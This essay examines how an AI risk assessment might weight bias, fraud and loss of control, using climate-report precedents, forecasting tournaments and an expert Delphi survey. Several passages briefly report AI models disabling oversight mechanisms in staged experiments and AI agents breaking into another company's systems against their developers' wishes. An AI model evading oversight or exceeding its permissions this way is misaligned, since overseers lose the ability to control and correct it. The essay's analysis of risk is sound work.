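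The same distortion occurs within research on bias. Casper and colleagues point out that Western discussions of fairness concentrate on race and gender, while caste, religion and 22 official languages also divide people in India. If writers gave each form of bias pages in proportion to its literature, discrimination against American applicants with Black-sounding names would get far more pages than discrimination against Indian applicants with low-caste surnames, and the difference would have little to do with which group AI systems treat worse.

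The second premise is too strong. Harm produces victims, lawsuits and news stories, which attract researchers, so a risk that hurts many people will probably be studied eventually. The premise is most convincing for harms without a precedent. Casper and colleagues give the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which made nine successful flights before it exploded on its tenth launch in 1986. Each success looked like more evidence of safety, which helped persuade engineers to disregard warnings.

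The third step also needs a qualification, because a risk can get more attention than the evidence supports, as well as less. El Louadi thinks commercial interests have inflated the fear of superintelligence, while Casper and colleagues suspect that companies facing regulation play risks down. Both could be right about different companies. But writers need to know the direction of a slant in the literature to correct for it, and nobody has established the direction for loss of control.

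### Sea level in the 2007 climate report

Climate science shows how the fourth step can work in practice. In 2001 the climate panel projected that the sea would rise by 9 to 88 centimetres between 1990 and 2100. In 2007 its range was 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s. Anyone comparing the two would have thought the worst case had become much less alarming.

Part of the difference came from a new baseline and a new method of calculation, but the panel had also excluded from its range any rapid future change in the flow of ice. Glaciologists had recently seen some glaciers in Greenland and Antarctica speed up as they flowed towards the sea, and existing models could not reproduce this. The panel's explanation was that "a basis in published literature is lacking". It added that the upper figures would rise by 10 to 20 centimetres if the extra flow grew in line with temperature, and it declined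 to give an upper limit.

Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues criticised this way of reporting in *The Limits of Consensus* (2007), arguing that once governments accept the basic science, they also need to understand the more extreme possibilities that a consensus may leave out. In 2013, with better models, the panel included rapid changes in the ice, and its range rose to 26 to 82 centimetres for almost the same period. The panel had followed the published evidence conscientiously in 2007, but its range was the same as if it had found that the ice would not speed up.

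The problem may extend beyond one range. Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013), in *Climate change prediction*, compared projections with later observations and concluded that climate scientists had tended to underestimate changes. They attributed this tendency, which they called "erring on the side of least drama", to professional habits such as restraint and scepticism. Michael Oppenheimer worked on both papers, so they are not entirely independent.

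Jehn, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *Betting on the best case*, counted how often the climate panel's reports mention each level of warming, compared this with how likely each level was, and found that warming of 3°C or more gets less attention than its likelihood would justify. One reason is probably political. Governments had adopted targets of 1.5°C and 2°C, and their request for a report on 1.5°C gave researchers a strong incentive to write the studies it would need.

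The comparison with AI has limits. Glaciologists had already measured ice flowing faster, and they knew that leaving this out would probably make the projected range of sea-level rise too low. Researchers who study loss of control have no comparable measurements, and some doubt that the mechanism would work at all. The sea-level case is good evidence that writers who follow the literature can hide a risk, but it does not show whether loss of control is a large one.

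### The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

Casper and colleagues argue that if governments demand too much evidence before they act, they may never collect the evidence they are waiting for. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how developers do their work. A ban on releasing certain models would be substantive, while a duty to register models or report incidents is process regulation. In their view, limited evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone a ban, but it is a reason to introduce reporting duties sooner, because these produce evidence. They list 15 measures of this kind.

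Casper and colleagues mainly criticized *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, a 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers. It argued that risks should meet a high evidentiary standard before governments adopt "highly committal policy". Casper and colleagues called its proposals unworkably vague. They also objected that five of the 17 authors had not disclosed ties to companies, although a later note acknowledged that some authors had unlisted affiliations.

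Five months later the disagreement looked smaller. In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, published in *Science*, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2025) state that policy should both draw on evidence and help to generate it. They want policymakers to respond to expert disagreement about a risk by collecting evidence faster. Bommasani also helped to lead a study for Governor Newsom, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which counts modelling, simulations and historical experience as evidence, along with observed harms. By that definition, there is considerably more evidence about loss of control than El Louadi would allow. Casper and Bommasani then joined the writing group of the 2026 Safety Report.

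They still seem to disagree about how far governments should go before the evidence arrives, but the people writing an assessment do not have to settle that. It is reasonable to ask for strong evidence before passing a law, because a law can impose large costs on companies and their customers. A page in a report costs very little and does not commit any government to anything. Even someone who thinks California was right to reject its bill could want a report to cover the risks the bill addressed.

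Defenders of the rule can accept nearly all of this and reply that writers should still include a risk when the evidence for it is weak, but cover it briefly and label the evidence as weak. In half a page, writers could tell a minister that models have disabled oversight mechanisms in staged experiments, that agents broke into another company's systems in 2026, and that nobody knows whether such behaviour would ever escape correction altogether. This seems a good answer to anyone who fears that the rule would remove loss of control from the assessment.

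Labelling gaps is a less convincing answer to the sea-level case, because the climate panel did label the gap, right next to the range. Many people still took 59 centimetres as the worst case, which is unsurprising when so many of them work from summaries. A label probably works better when it changes the figure itself. The panel could, for example, have printed the range with no upper end.

Weaker evidence also takes more space to explain. A reader can understand a well-designed experiment on biased hiring from two sentences. To judge a staged experiment on an AI agent, they need to know what the researchers told the agent, what it had access to, and why its behaviour might or might not recur elsewhere. By contrast, hundreds of experiments on bias may support a single finding that writers could state firmly in half a page. They could use the rest of the section to explain how little anyone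 knows about how many people have lost a job or a loan because of bias.

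## Weighting by probability

Writers who think the amount of research on a risk is a poor guide to how much space it deserves could instead give the most pages to the most likely risks. In 2022, this might have served readers better on AI fraud. Evidence of it was still thin, but anyone who knew how cheap it was becoming to clone a voice would probably have expected voice-cloning scams to spread.

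### Why the likelier risk might come first

People mostly plan for what will probably happen. A police chief assigning ten detectives wants to know which crimes her force will face next year, and she has little use for a long section on a danger that will almost certainly not arise during her tenure.

A probability can also be checked against what happens. Forecasting tournaments do this with the Brier score, which *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) defines as the squared difference between the probability someone gave and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives an event 80% scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, while someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25 every time. A single score means little, but over many questions careful forecasters get better scores. According to *Artificial General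 Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a tournament that a US intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015 showed that keeping score can identify people who do substantially better than the baseline. The best of them became known as superforecasters. A page count based on the number of studies can't be checked this way, because no later event could prove it wrong.

### An event, a period and a scenario

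Assessors can assign a probability to a specific outcome, but not to a broad category such as "fraud" or "loss of control". The probability that some AI fraud occurs this year is 1, because it has already occurred. The probability that AI fraud doubles total scam losses by 2030 is less than 1, and estimating it requires deciding whose count of losses to use, which year to start from, and how to separate the losses AI caused from the rest.

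The nearest published forecast comes from the Forecasting Research Institute. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the panel of computer scientists, economists, technologists, superforecasters and members of the public that the institute regularly surveys. For the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), panellists predicted the losses from cyber-enabled crime that people report to the FBI, which came to nearly $21 billion in 2025. The median expert expected $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and AI remains a capable assistant to human workers. The median rose to $70 billion if progress is rapid and AI can match or surpass the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks by 2030.

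Losses would more than double in either scenario, so a police chief could reasonably plan for that increase. But the FBI's total covers far more than AI fraud, and it had already doubled between 2022 and 2025. The $24 billion difference between the two scenarios is a rough measure of the losses the experts think faster AI would add, and the rest of the forecast is not very informative about AI.

A forecasting question can also be clear without being useful for policy. Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, give an example in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). The forecasting website Metaculus put the chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040 at 96%, but its question defined parity by performance in graduate exams in maths, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the forecast but thought the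 definition was too weak to mean much for policy.

The Forecasting Research Institute revised the first report on its panel after critics noticed that it had misdescribed one of its own questions, according to the discussion under *Introducing LEAP*. The question had asked panellists to predict what the panel would later conclude, rather than how likely the event was.

### How the list of risks changes the ranking

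The ranking also depends on how writers divide the risks. In an invented example, a panel estimates the chance that each of four AI harms will cost people in one country at least £1 billion within five years. It gives bias 30%, and voice scams, fake investment schemes and blackmail 20% each, so bias ranks first on this list.

Grouping the same risks differently can change their ranking. If the editor merges the three kinds of fraud into one entry and they are independent, the chance that at least one of them passes £1 billion is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%, and fraud ranks first. (The merged figure would stay at 20% if the three always happened together, and would be 60% if no two could happen together.) The editor could instead leave fraud in three parts and split bias into hiring and lending. If those two had equal and independent chances, each would have about 16% and rank below every kind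 of fraud.

Real lists have the same problem. The AI Risk Repository, for example, has two categories for bias but includes fraud as only part of one. The Delphi study, a 2025 survey of experts, used those categories, and Saeri and colleagues concede in a footnote that an AI system that helps someone make a bioweapon plausibly belongs in two of them.

Merging risks can also make an unfamiliar one look familiar. In the institute's 2026 survey, the median expert gave a 62% chance, and the median superforecaster 70%, that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. Members of the public gave 35%. Someone could quote the 62% to make loss of control seem likely, but the panellists mostly had in mind errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, and cyberattacks, followed by military systems, transport accidents and deliberate misuse.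 Most of these can happen without a loss of control.

### Two certainties and a forecast

AI systems are certain to cause some bias and some fraud this year, so probability cannot rank the two risks. Writers could set a higher threshold, such as whether each will seriously harm a million people in a year, but they would then have to judge severity by deciding how many rejected job applications equal one emptied bank account.

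Loss of control ranks third by probability. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists personal estimates from less than 0.01%, by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to 99.9%, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, so even the highest is short of certainty. Some of these estimates are for extinction and others for permanent disempowerment.

The ranking changes only if writers pick a much milder event, such as "AI agents break into another company's systems against their developer's wishes." That event, which is not itself a loss of control, happened at Hugging Face in July 2026, so its probability is also one. All three risks would then tie, and probability would not rank them.

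### What forecasters have said about AI catastrophe

Large surveys have mostly asked about extinction or mass death, which differ from loss of control. People might lose control of AI and survive, and someone might kill millions with an AI system that followed its instructions.

The best-known exercise is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022 with 169 superforecasters and experts in fields such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first forecast alone, then discussed the questions within their own group, and finally joined mixed groups of superforecasters and experts. They could revise their forecasts at each stage, and most spent dozens of hours on the exercise. The median AI expert still gave AI a 3% chance of causing human extinction by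 2100, about eight times the median superforecaster's 0.38%. Experts also disagreed among themselves, with a quarter answering 0.25% or less and a quarter 12% or more.

For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues wrote in 2023 to about 20,000 people who had published in six leading AI venues, and 2,778 replied. They randomly assigned respondents to one of three versions of a question about extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% for two versions. It was 10% for the third, which asked about the same outcome resulting from humans' inability to control future AI systems. These medians are inconsistent, because an outcome with one particular cause can't be likelier than the same outcome from any cause. Presumably, respondents were giving round numbers to a question few of them had worked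 through, and the mention of control brought a worrying scenario to mind.

People often suspect that worried researchers were more likely to answer this survey. Grace replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the invitation did not mention risk, and that people who had barely thought about the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. This seems a good reply, though it also means many answers came from people who had barely thought about the subject. Who answers can still affect the result. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience of a Harvard event on AI risk gave a median between 40% and 60% when asked a similar question.

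The most informative recent figures come from the institute's survey of May and June 2026, because panellists answered for stated dates and under both scenarios. They estimated the probability of a catastrophe, directly caused by AI, that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years.

| Who answered | Event | Period and scenario | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes human extinction | By 2100 | 0.38% |
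| AI experts, 2022 | AI causes human extinction | By 2100 | 3% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | No end date | 5% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | The same, because humans cannot control AI | No end date | 10% |
| Expert panel, 2026 | AI kills more than 10% of people within five years | By 2030, slow progress | 0.08% |
| Expert panel, 2026 | The same | By 2030, rapid progress | 1% |
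| Expert panel, 2026 | The same | By 2100, slow progress | 2% |
| Expert panel, 2026 | The same | By 2100, rapid progress | 10% |

The panel's figures for one event differ by a factor of 125, depending on the date and the scenario. Quoting only the highest or the lowest would mislead the reader, even though each is a real forecast.

Some prominent warnings give no probability. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quotes the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who sees "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Christiano names the right event, which most of the surveys do not. But forecasters could not score his warning, because two people who agreed with every word might have probabilities of 2% and 40% in mind.

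### How well forecasters have predicted AI

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports results for the 38 tournament questions that could be scored by 2025. On four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% probability to one of those outcomes, a gold-medal performance by AI at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

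Underestimates continued after that. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, recalls that in December 2024 over 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a long-standing mathematical problem such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems. Todd adds that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. According to Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, leading human and AI forecasters had given this a 5% chance of happening in 2026 as late as that summer. He calls AI an anomalous field where techniques that work well elsewhere seem to break down.

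Forecasters may also have underestimated the risk of catastrophe, because the 2026 panel thought rapid progress more dangerous. Someone who gives rapid progress a 25% chance and slow progress 75% would put the chance of the catastrophe the panel considered at roughly 0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2%, or 4%, by 2100. Someone who reversed those weights would get 8%. Forecasters who have repeatedly expected too little progress should probably move their estimates toward 8%.

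But that corrects only for the speed of progress. Forecasts of AI's effects on the world have been both too low and too high. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scored the 2025 predictions of 421 people, most of them worried about AI. They were close on most benchmarks. They expected three leading companies to have $16 billion in annualised revenue, but the true figure was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's biggest problem, and only about 0.6% did.

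Forecasters who are accurate in the short run also disagree about the long run. The tournament's superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate on the questions the institute has scored, and the institute found almost no correlation between forecasters' accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk. Accuracy scores make probability attractive as a weight, but an assessment's writers cannot yet use them to decide whether to trust the 3% or the 0.38%.

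### Are the numbers fit to use?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not use estimates of extinction risk from AI at all. Their argument goes as follows:

1. A forecaster can justify a probability by past cases, by a theory of how the event comes about, or by a record of good judgement.
2. Nothing in the past is enough like extinction by AI to serve as a set of comparable cases.
3. No theory of AI progress and its control is reliable enough to calculate from. Asteroids differ here because scientists can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts and know the physics.
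4. A good record on other questions is no evidence of skill on this one.
5. So the estimates are guesses, and a government cannot justify limits on people's freedom by pointing to them.

The second and third steps are hard to dispute. The gap between the tournament's two groups suggests the same, as does the institute's observation that few people changed their minds despite cash incentives to persuade others.

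For the fourth step they add a mathematical argument that scoring forecasts cannot expose someone who exaggerates rare risks. They imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event, and another who also knows it but never forecasts below 1%. If the two answer different questions, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take about a trillion questions for the Brier score to show reliably who is better. So many are needed because only one question in a hundred concerns an event with a probability below 1%, and the penalty for overstating that probability is tiny.

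An examiner could test small probabilities far better by asking only about rare events. Suppose a forecaster gives 1% to each of 300 unrelated events whose true chances are one in a million. If 1% were right, about three should happen, and the chance of none happening would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or roughly 5%. When none happened, the examiner would have good reason to suspect that the forecaster had exaggerated. This weakens the argument from scoring. The harder problem is that someone who judges dam failures and plane crashes well may still have no idea how likely loss of control over AI is.

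Narayanan and Kapoor also give reasons to expect estimates to be too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people worried about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Narayanan and Kapoor set aside the reasons for underestimates because, in their view, those who want to restrict AI carry the burden of proof. That makes sense for a law, but it doesn't apply to writers who are only deciding how to describe a risk, and they should look for errors in both directions.

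The usual reply is that nobody can avoid guessing at probabilities. Grace writes that policy decisions are already bets on the future, so the choice is between stated and unstated guesses. A Metaculus employee who answered the essay in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* adds that numerical estimates let people track who predicts AI progress correctly. Narayanan and Kapoor make unstated guesses themselves. They write that restricting AI development would probably increase extinction risk, and a commenter on the essay asked how they could know this if estimates of that risk are so unreliable.

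The reply proves less than Grace suggests, though. A decision implies only that a probability lies above or below some level. A government might require companies to report AI incidents whether it thought the risk was 0.1% or 20%. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies like this, which help even if the risk is negligible. They developed the idea in their later essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), where they argue for making society resilient to many possible failures so that less depends on forecasting any one of them. The commenter's objection applies here too, since a policy should also work if the risk is high.

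Assessment writers could draw on both sides by printing the range of estimates, saying who gave each one and for what event, and explaining that nobody can yet tell which group to believe. Narayanan and Kapoor would probably accept much of this, because they praise the tournament for publishing its forecasters' reasoning and object mainly to bare averages from surveys.

The dispute over the probability of loss of control hardly affects a ranking by probability alone, because loss of control comes third at both 0.38% and 20%. It matters a little more if writers divide pages in proportion to probability. In a 20-page report that treats bias and fraud as certain, loss of control would get a line or two at 0.38% and about a page at 10%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* reports that Bengio has put his own estimate of catastrophe at 20%, and even that would get less than two pages, compared with nine each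 for bias and fraud. The latest Safety Report instead gives more pages to loss of control than to bias or fraud.

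## Weighting by severity and by expected harm

Ranking by probability puts loss of control last because it leaves out how much worse the end of human control over machines would be than an emptied bank account. Anyone who thinks loss of control deserves more than a page or two must also be considering severity. Writers could do this by ranking the risks by severity alone or by expected harm, which is severity multiplied by probability.

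### Planning for the worst

The case for ranking AI risks by severity is that societies recover from most harms and learn from them, but cannot learn from one that is irreversible. Similarly, engineers design a dam for the largest flood they can justify, rather than the one they expect next spring, because the people living below it get no second chance if it fails. People also often agree about severity even when they disagree about probability. Researchers' personal estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe range from under 0.01% to 99.9%, yet these researchers would presumably all accept that human extinction is worse than a wave of voice scams.

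In May 2023 hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement by the Center for AI Safety that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It compared these risks by scale and gave no probability for any of them. Bengio and 24 co-authors made a fuller case in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (*Science*, 2024). They warned that unchecked AI development could end in a large-scale loss of life and in the marginalisation or extinction of humanity, and they asked companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. They did not rely on severity alone, because they also argued that very powerful systems could plausibly arrive within this decade or the next.

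Hardly anyone relies on severity alone, because every risk has a terrible worst case if nobody has to explain how it would come about. A fraudster could clone a president's voice and start a nuclear war, which would make fraud an extinction risk. A government could use a biased system to decide whom to kill. If severity alone set the weights, writers could get more pages for their subject by imagining a worse outcome, and the three test risks would soon rank equally.

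### Keeping the worst case within limits

British officials try to prevent this in the National Risk Register, the public version of a classified assessment. For each risk they write a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst form it could take, excluding highly unlikely variations. They then score the scenario from 1 to 5 for both likelihood and impact. In the 2023 edition, the likelihood levels run from below 0.2% to above 25%. A scenario that kills up to eight people scores 1 for deaths, and one that kills more than 1,000 scores 5. Each step up multiplies the probability or the number of deaths by about five, so a scenario that is one step less likely and one step deadlier has roughly the same expected deaths. But the top level for deaths has no upper limit, so a pandemic that kills hundreds of thousands of people gets the same score as a disaster that kills 1,100.

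This method depends heavily on what officials consider reasonable. The 2017 edition listed emerging infectious diseases separately from pandemic flu, and its scenario for one had several thousand people falling ill and up to 100 dying. Covid-19 then killed more than 200,000 people in Britain. When officials exclude highly unlikely variations, they also exclude any they wrongly judge to be highly unlikely.

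In 2021 the climate panel took a different approach and reported low-likelihood, high-impact outcomes next to its main projections. It defined these as outcomes whose probability is low or poorly known but whose effects could be very large. Its treatment of sea level shows how far it had moved since 2007. For the highest emissions scenario, the panel projected a likely rise of 0.63 to 1.01 metres by 2100. It added, with low confidence, that a rise approaching two metres could not be ruled out because scientists understand the ice sheets too poorly. This statement appears in the summary for policymakers, so people who read only the summary should not mistake one metre for the worst case. The panel included the outcome there because of its severity, and the uncertainty affected only the wording.

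In *Climate Endgame* (2022), Luke Kemp and ten colleagues argued that researchers still neglected the worst outcomes of climate change. They wanted studies of whether warming could lead to worldwide societal collapse or even human extinction, including how climate shocks might spread through conflict, political instability and financial crises. They also asked the climate panel for a special report on catastrophic climate change. Matthew Burgess, Roger Pielke Jr. and Justin Ritchie replied in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated* (2022) that climate research already relies heavily on emissions scenarios that have become implausible. Kemp's group answered that catastrophic risks were neglected, plausible and safe to study.

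Both sides could be right about the literature. A paper can assume very high emissions and still examine only an ordinary effect, such as a fall in crop yields, so extreme scenarios may be common even though few people study collapse. Something similar may be true of AI, where people often talk about extinction but have published much less on the steps that would lead to it. An assessment could reasonably cover those steps without repeating the warnings of extinction.

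For bias, a reasonable worst case might be several countries at once repeating the mistake of the Dutch tax authority, which wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare-benefit fraud after using a risk-scoring system that treated foreign nationality as a warning sign. Many families fell deep into debt, and the Dutch government resigned in 2021. For fraud, it might be a run on a bank caused by a flood of cloned voices. For loss of control, agents like those that broke into Hugging Face might spread through systems a country depends on, and engineers might need months to remove them. Of the three test risks, loss of control would probably rank first on severity, though by a much smaller margin than if its worst case were extinction.

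But that ranking depends on which scenarios the writers accepted as reasonable. Someone who considers a permanent loss of control highly unlikely would exclude it, while someone who gives it a 5% chance would not. The ranking therefore still relies on probability estimates, and it would be more honest to write them down as numbers, because nobody can check them otherwise.

### Multiplying by the probability

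Expected harm does that. If a risk could lead to several outcomes, no two of which can happen together, and each outcome has a probability *p* and a severity *s*, then

expected harm = *p*₁*s*₁ + *p*₂*s*₂ + … + *p*ₙ*s*ₙ.

Risk managers commonly use something close to expected-harm weighting. According to Saeri and colleagues, the international standard ISO 31000 advises organisations to rank risks by likelihood-weighted impact and to divide their efforts in proportion to expected harm. The European Union's AI Act defines risk as the "combination of the probability of an occurrence of harm" and its severity, but leaves open whether to multiply the two.

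In an invented example, bias causes 20 arbitrary units of harm a year and fraud causes 100, and both are certain. Loss of control would cause 10,000 units. Its expected yearly harm exceeds that of bias when its yearly probability is above 0.2% (20 ÷ 10,000), and that of fraud when its probability is above 1% (100 ÷ 10,000). The table shows how an editor with 20 pages would divide them in proportion to expected harm.

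| Probability of loss of control | Its expected harm | Pages for bias | Pages for fraud | Pages for loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | 3.1 | 15.4 | 1.5 |
| 0.5% | 50 | 2.4 | 11.8 | 5.9 |
| 3% | 300 | 1.0 | 4.8 | 14.3 |

Loss of control ranks last in the first row, second in the next and first in the last, so the order of the three risks depends on the probability that experts dispute most. Forecasts of the probability of human extinction by AI, such as the superforecasters' 0.38% and the AI experts' 3%, fall on both sides of 1%. Those figures concern a different event over a much longer period, so they don't belong in this table, but they show how wide the disagreement is.

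The formula sums over all outcomes, but people arguing about the worst case, whether to stress it or dismiss it, often leave out the less severe ones. Suppose there is also a 5% chance that AI agents escape control for a few weeks and cause 600 units of harm before engineers remove them. That outcome adds 0.05 × 600, or 30 units, which is enough to put loss of control ahead of bias even if permanent loss of control is impossible.

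The ranking also depends on how writers summarise disagreement among experts. Suppose five experts put the probability of the 10,000-unit outcome at 0.1%, 0.1%, 0.3%, 1% and 10%. The median is 0.3%, which gives an expected harm of 30 and puts loss of control between bias and fraud. The mean is 2.3%, which gives 230 and puts it first. Surveys usually report medians because one extreme answer hardly affects them. But someone who thinks each expert is equally likely to be right should use the mean, and the highest estimate accounts for about 87% of the mean here.

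### How 272 experts rated the risks

Saeri and colleagues, who work mainly at MIT and the University of Queensland, have made the most systematic attempt to compare AI risks in this way. They ran a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. The study had three rounds, in September, October and November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts, who came from 37 countries, completed all of them.

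Apart from one question about their top concerns, the experts rated only the risks they said they knew about. The number who claimed expertise ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for the lack of transparency in AI systems. It was 93 for fraud, 100 for discrimination, and 125 for what Saeri and colleagues call misalignment, meaning AI that pursues its own goals in conflict with human ones. Loss of control is not one of the 24 categories, and misalignment is the closest to it.

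For each risk, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm that might occur by 2030. They did this once for each of two scenarios. In "business as usual", governments and organisations introduce no new safeguards aimed at AI. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The levels covered ten kinds of harm, three of which are shown here.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Unequal treatment |
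|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most noticeable bias |
| 2. Minor | Moderate to severe injuries | $10,000 to $1 million | Clear to systemic discrimination |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Widespread to institutionalised discrimination |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Systemic oppression to apartheid-like conditions |
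| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Systemic oppression worldwide |

MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the project, explains next to its chart of the results that if a risk could do several kinds of harm, the experts had to use the highest level that applied. The researchers then averaged the levels, using the probabilities as weights. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* gives the example of a risk with a 20% chance of negligible harm (level 1), 30% minor (2), 30% substantial (3), 15% severe (4) and 5% catastrophic (5). Multiplying each level by its probability gives 0.2, 0.6, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.25, which add up to a mean severity of 2.55.

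The five risks with the highest mean severity under business as usual were these.

| Risk | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9 to 26.4 |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0 to 21.6 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1 to 27.5 |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1 to 24.8 |
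| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9 to 18.1 |

Bias, fraud and misalignment, the three test risks, are not on this list, so each has a mean of 3.44 or less. The experts gave misalignment about a 17% chance of catastrophe, clearly more than they gave false information, although false information has a higher mean. They gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe.

With pragmatic mitigations, the figures fell to 9% for misalignment, 12% for both dangerous capabilities and weapons, and 7% for competitive dynamics. Environmental harm, inequality and power centralisation stayed above 10%, so ranking risks by the chance of catastrophe that remains after mitigation would put environmental harm above misalignment. That would be awkward for both international assessments, whose current editions say little about the environment. Saeri and colleagues did not ask why some risks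 fell further than others, and they point out that a higher figure has more room to fall.

The experts also chose the three risks that worried them most. They most often chose weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%) and power centralisation (23.5%). Overreliance on AI ranked eighth out of 24 on this question but twentieth on severity. Everyone could choose from all the risks on this question, so some of the difference may come from people worrying about subjects they know less well.

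### How much to trust a 20% chance of catastrophe

A 21.5% chance of catastrophe within five years is much higher than the estimates from earlier forecasting exercises, including the 2022 tournament, which ranged from 0.01% to 0.35% for an AI catastrophe by 2030. Saeri and colleagues point out that their definition is more lenient, since it requires 1 million deaths where the tournament required 800 million. A loss of $100 billion would meet it even with no deaths. They also acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues, and that specialists may be especially worried about their own subjects.

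The way the experts gave their answers may also have raised the figures. Psychologists have found that people who divide a probability among listed categories tend to drift towards equal shares, particularly when they know little. An expert with no idea might put 20 points on each level, which gives a 20% chance of catastrophe and a mean severity of 3. The highest estimates of catastrophe in the study are close to 20%. This similarity doesn't prove that the experts were guessing, since their mean severities for the top risks were well above 3. But a drift towards equal shares would help explain why all 24 risks kept at least a 5% chance of catastrophe even with mitigations, including exposure to toxic content, which one expert wrote was unlikely to cause a catastrophe by itself within five years.

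The categories also overlap. A bioweapon made with AI belongs in two of them, and some categories are harms while others are causes of harm, such as competitive dynamics and governance failure. If a company had rushed out the model that helped to make the weapon, an expert could count deaths from the weapon under those headings too. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) reports the researchers' warning not to combine the figures, because the categories overlap and the scenarios may interact. It would therefore be wrong to treat 18 risks that each have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe as independent and conclude that the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%.

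### How the scale decides the ranking

Saeri and colleagues' top five risks have almost identical mean severity scores, but the highest chance of catastrophe among them is about 1.7 times the lowest. The means hide this difference because a mean gives every step on the scale equal weight, so moving from negligible to minor adds one point, as does moving from severe to catastrophic. Measured in money, each of the middle steps is about a hundredfold increase.

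In a forecast for discrimination, one expert gave biased hiring, lending and healthcare systems a 70% chance of doing substantial harm and a 30% chance of doing severe harm. The table compares that forecast with an invented risk that has a 40% chance of negligible harm, 10% minor, 10% substantial, 15% severe and 25% catastrophic. The last row counts minor harm as $100,000, substantial harm as $10 million, severe harm as $1 billion and catastrophic harm as $100 billion.

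| Way of ranking | One expert on discrimination | Invented risk | Ranks higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean level | 3.30 | 2.75 | Discrimination |
| Chance of substantial harm or worse | 100% | 50% | Discrimination |
| Chance of severe harm or worse | 30% | 40% | Invented risk |
| Chance of catastrophic harm | 0% | 25% | Invented risk |
| Expected loss in dollars | $0.3 billion | $25 billion | Invented risk |

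The invented risk has about 80 times the expected loss, yet it ranks lower on the mean. People have used all but the last of these measures on the same survey. Saeri and colleagues rank risks by the mean. MIT FutureTech's chart plots the mean against the chance of substantial harm or worse. *Unmitigated?* (2026), which compares the risks that the world's largest companies acknowledge with the experts' ratings, uses the chance of severe or catastrophic harm. On MIT's *AI Priority Risk View*, readers can choose a measure from a menu and see the order change. The mean is probably the worst choice for anyone who cares about expected harm, because it averages labels.

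The boundaries between severity levels also matter. In the pilot version of the survey, catastrophic financial loss began at $10 billion. Saeri and colleagues raised it to $100 billion after six experts had tried the survey, because some risks were already causing more than $10 billion of damage a year. Under the old boundary, experts would have had to rate those risks as almost certainly catastrophic, and familiar risks might have filled the top of the list. The new boundary left a gap in the scale, since a loss of $50 billion is neither severe nor catastrophic. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge the gap and explain that adding a level to close it would have made the survey harder to answer.

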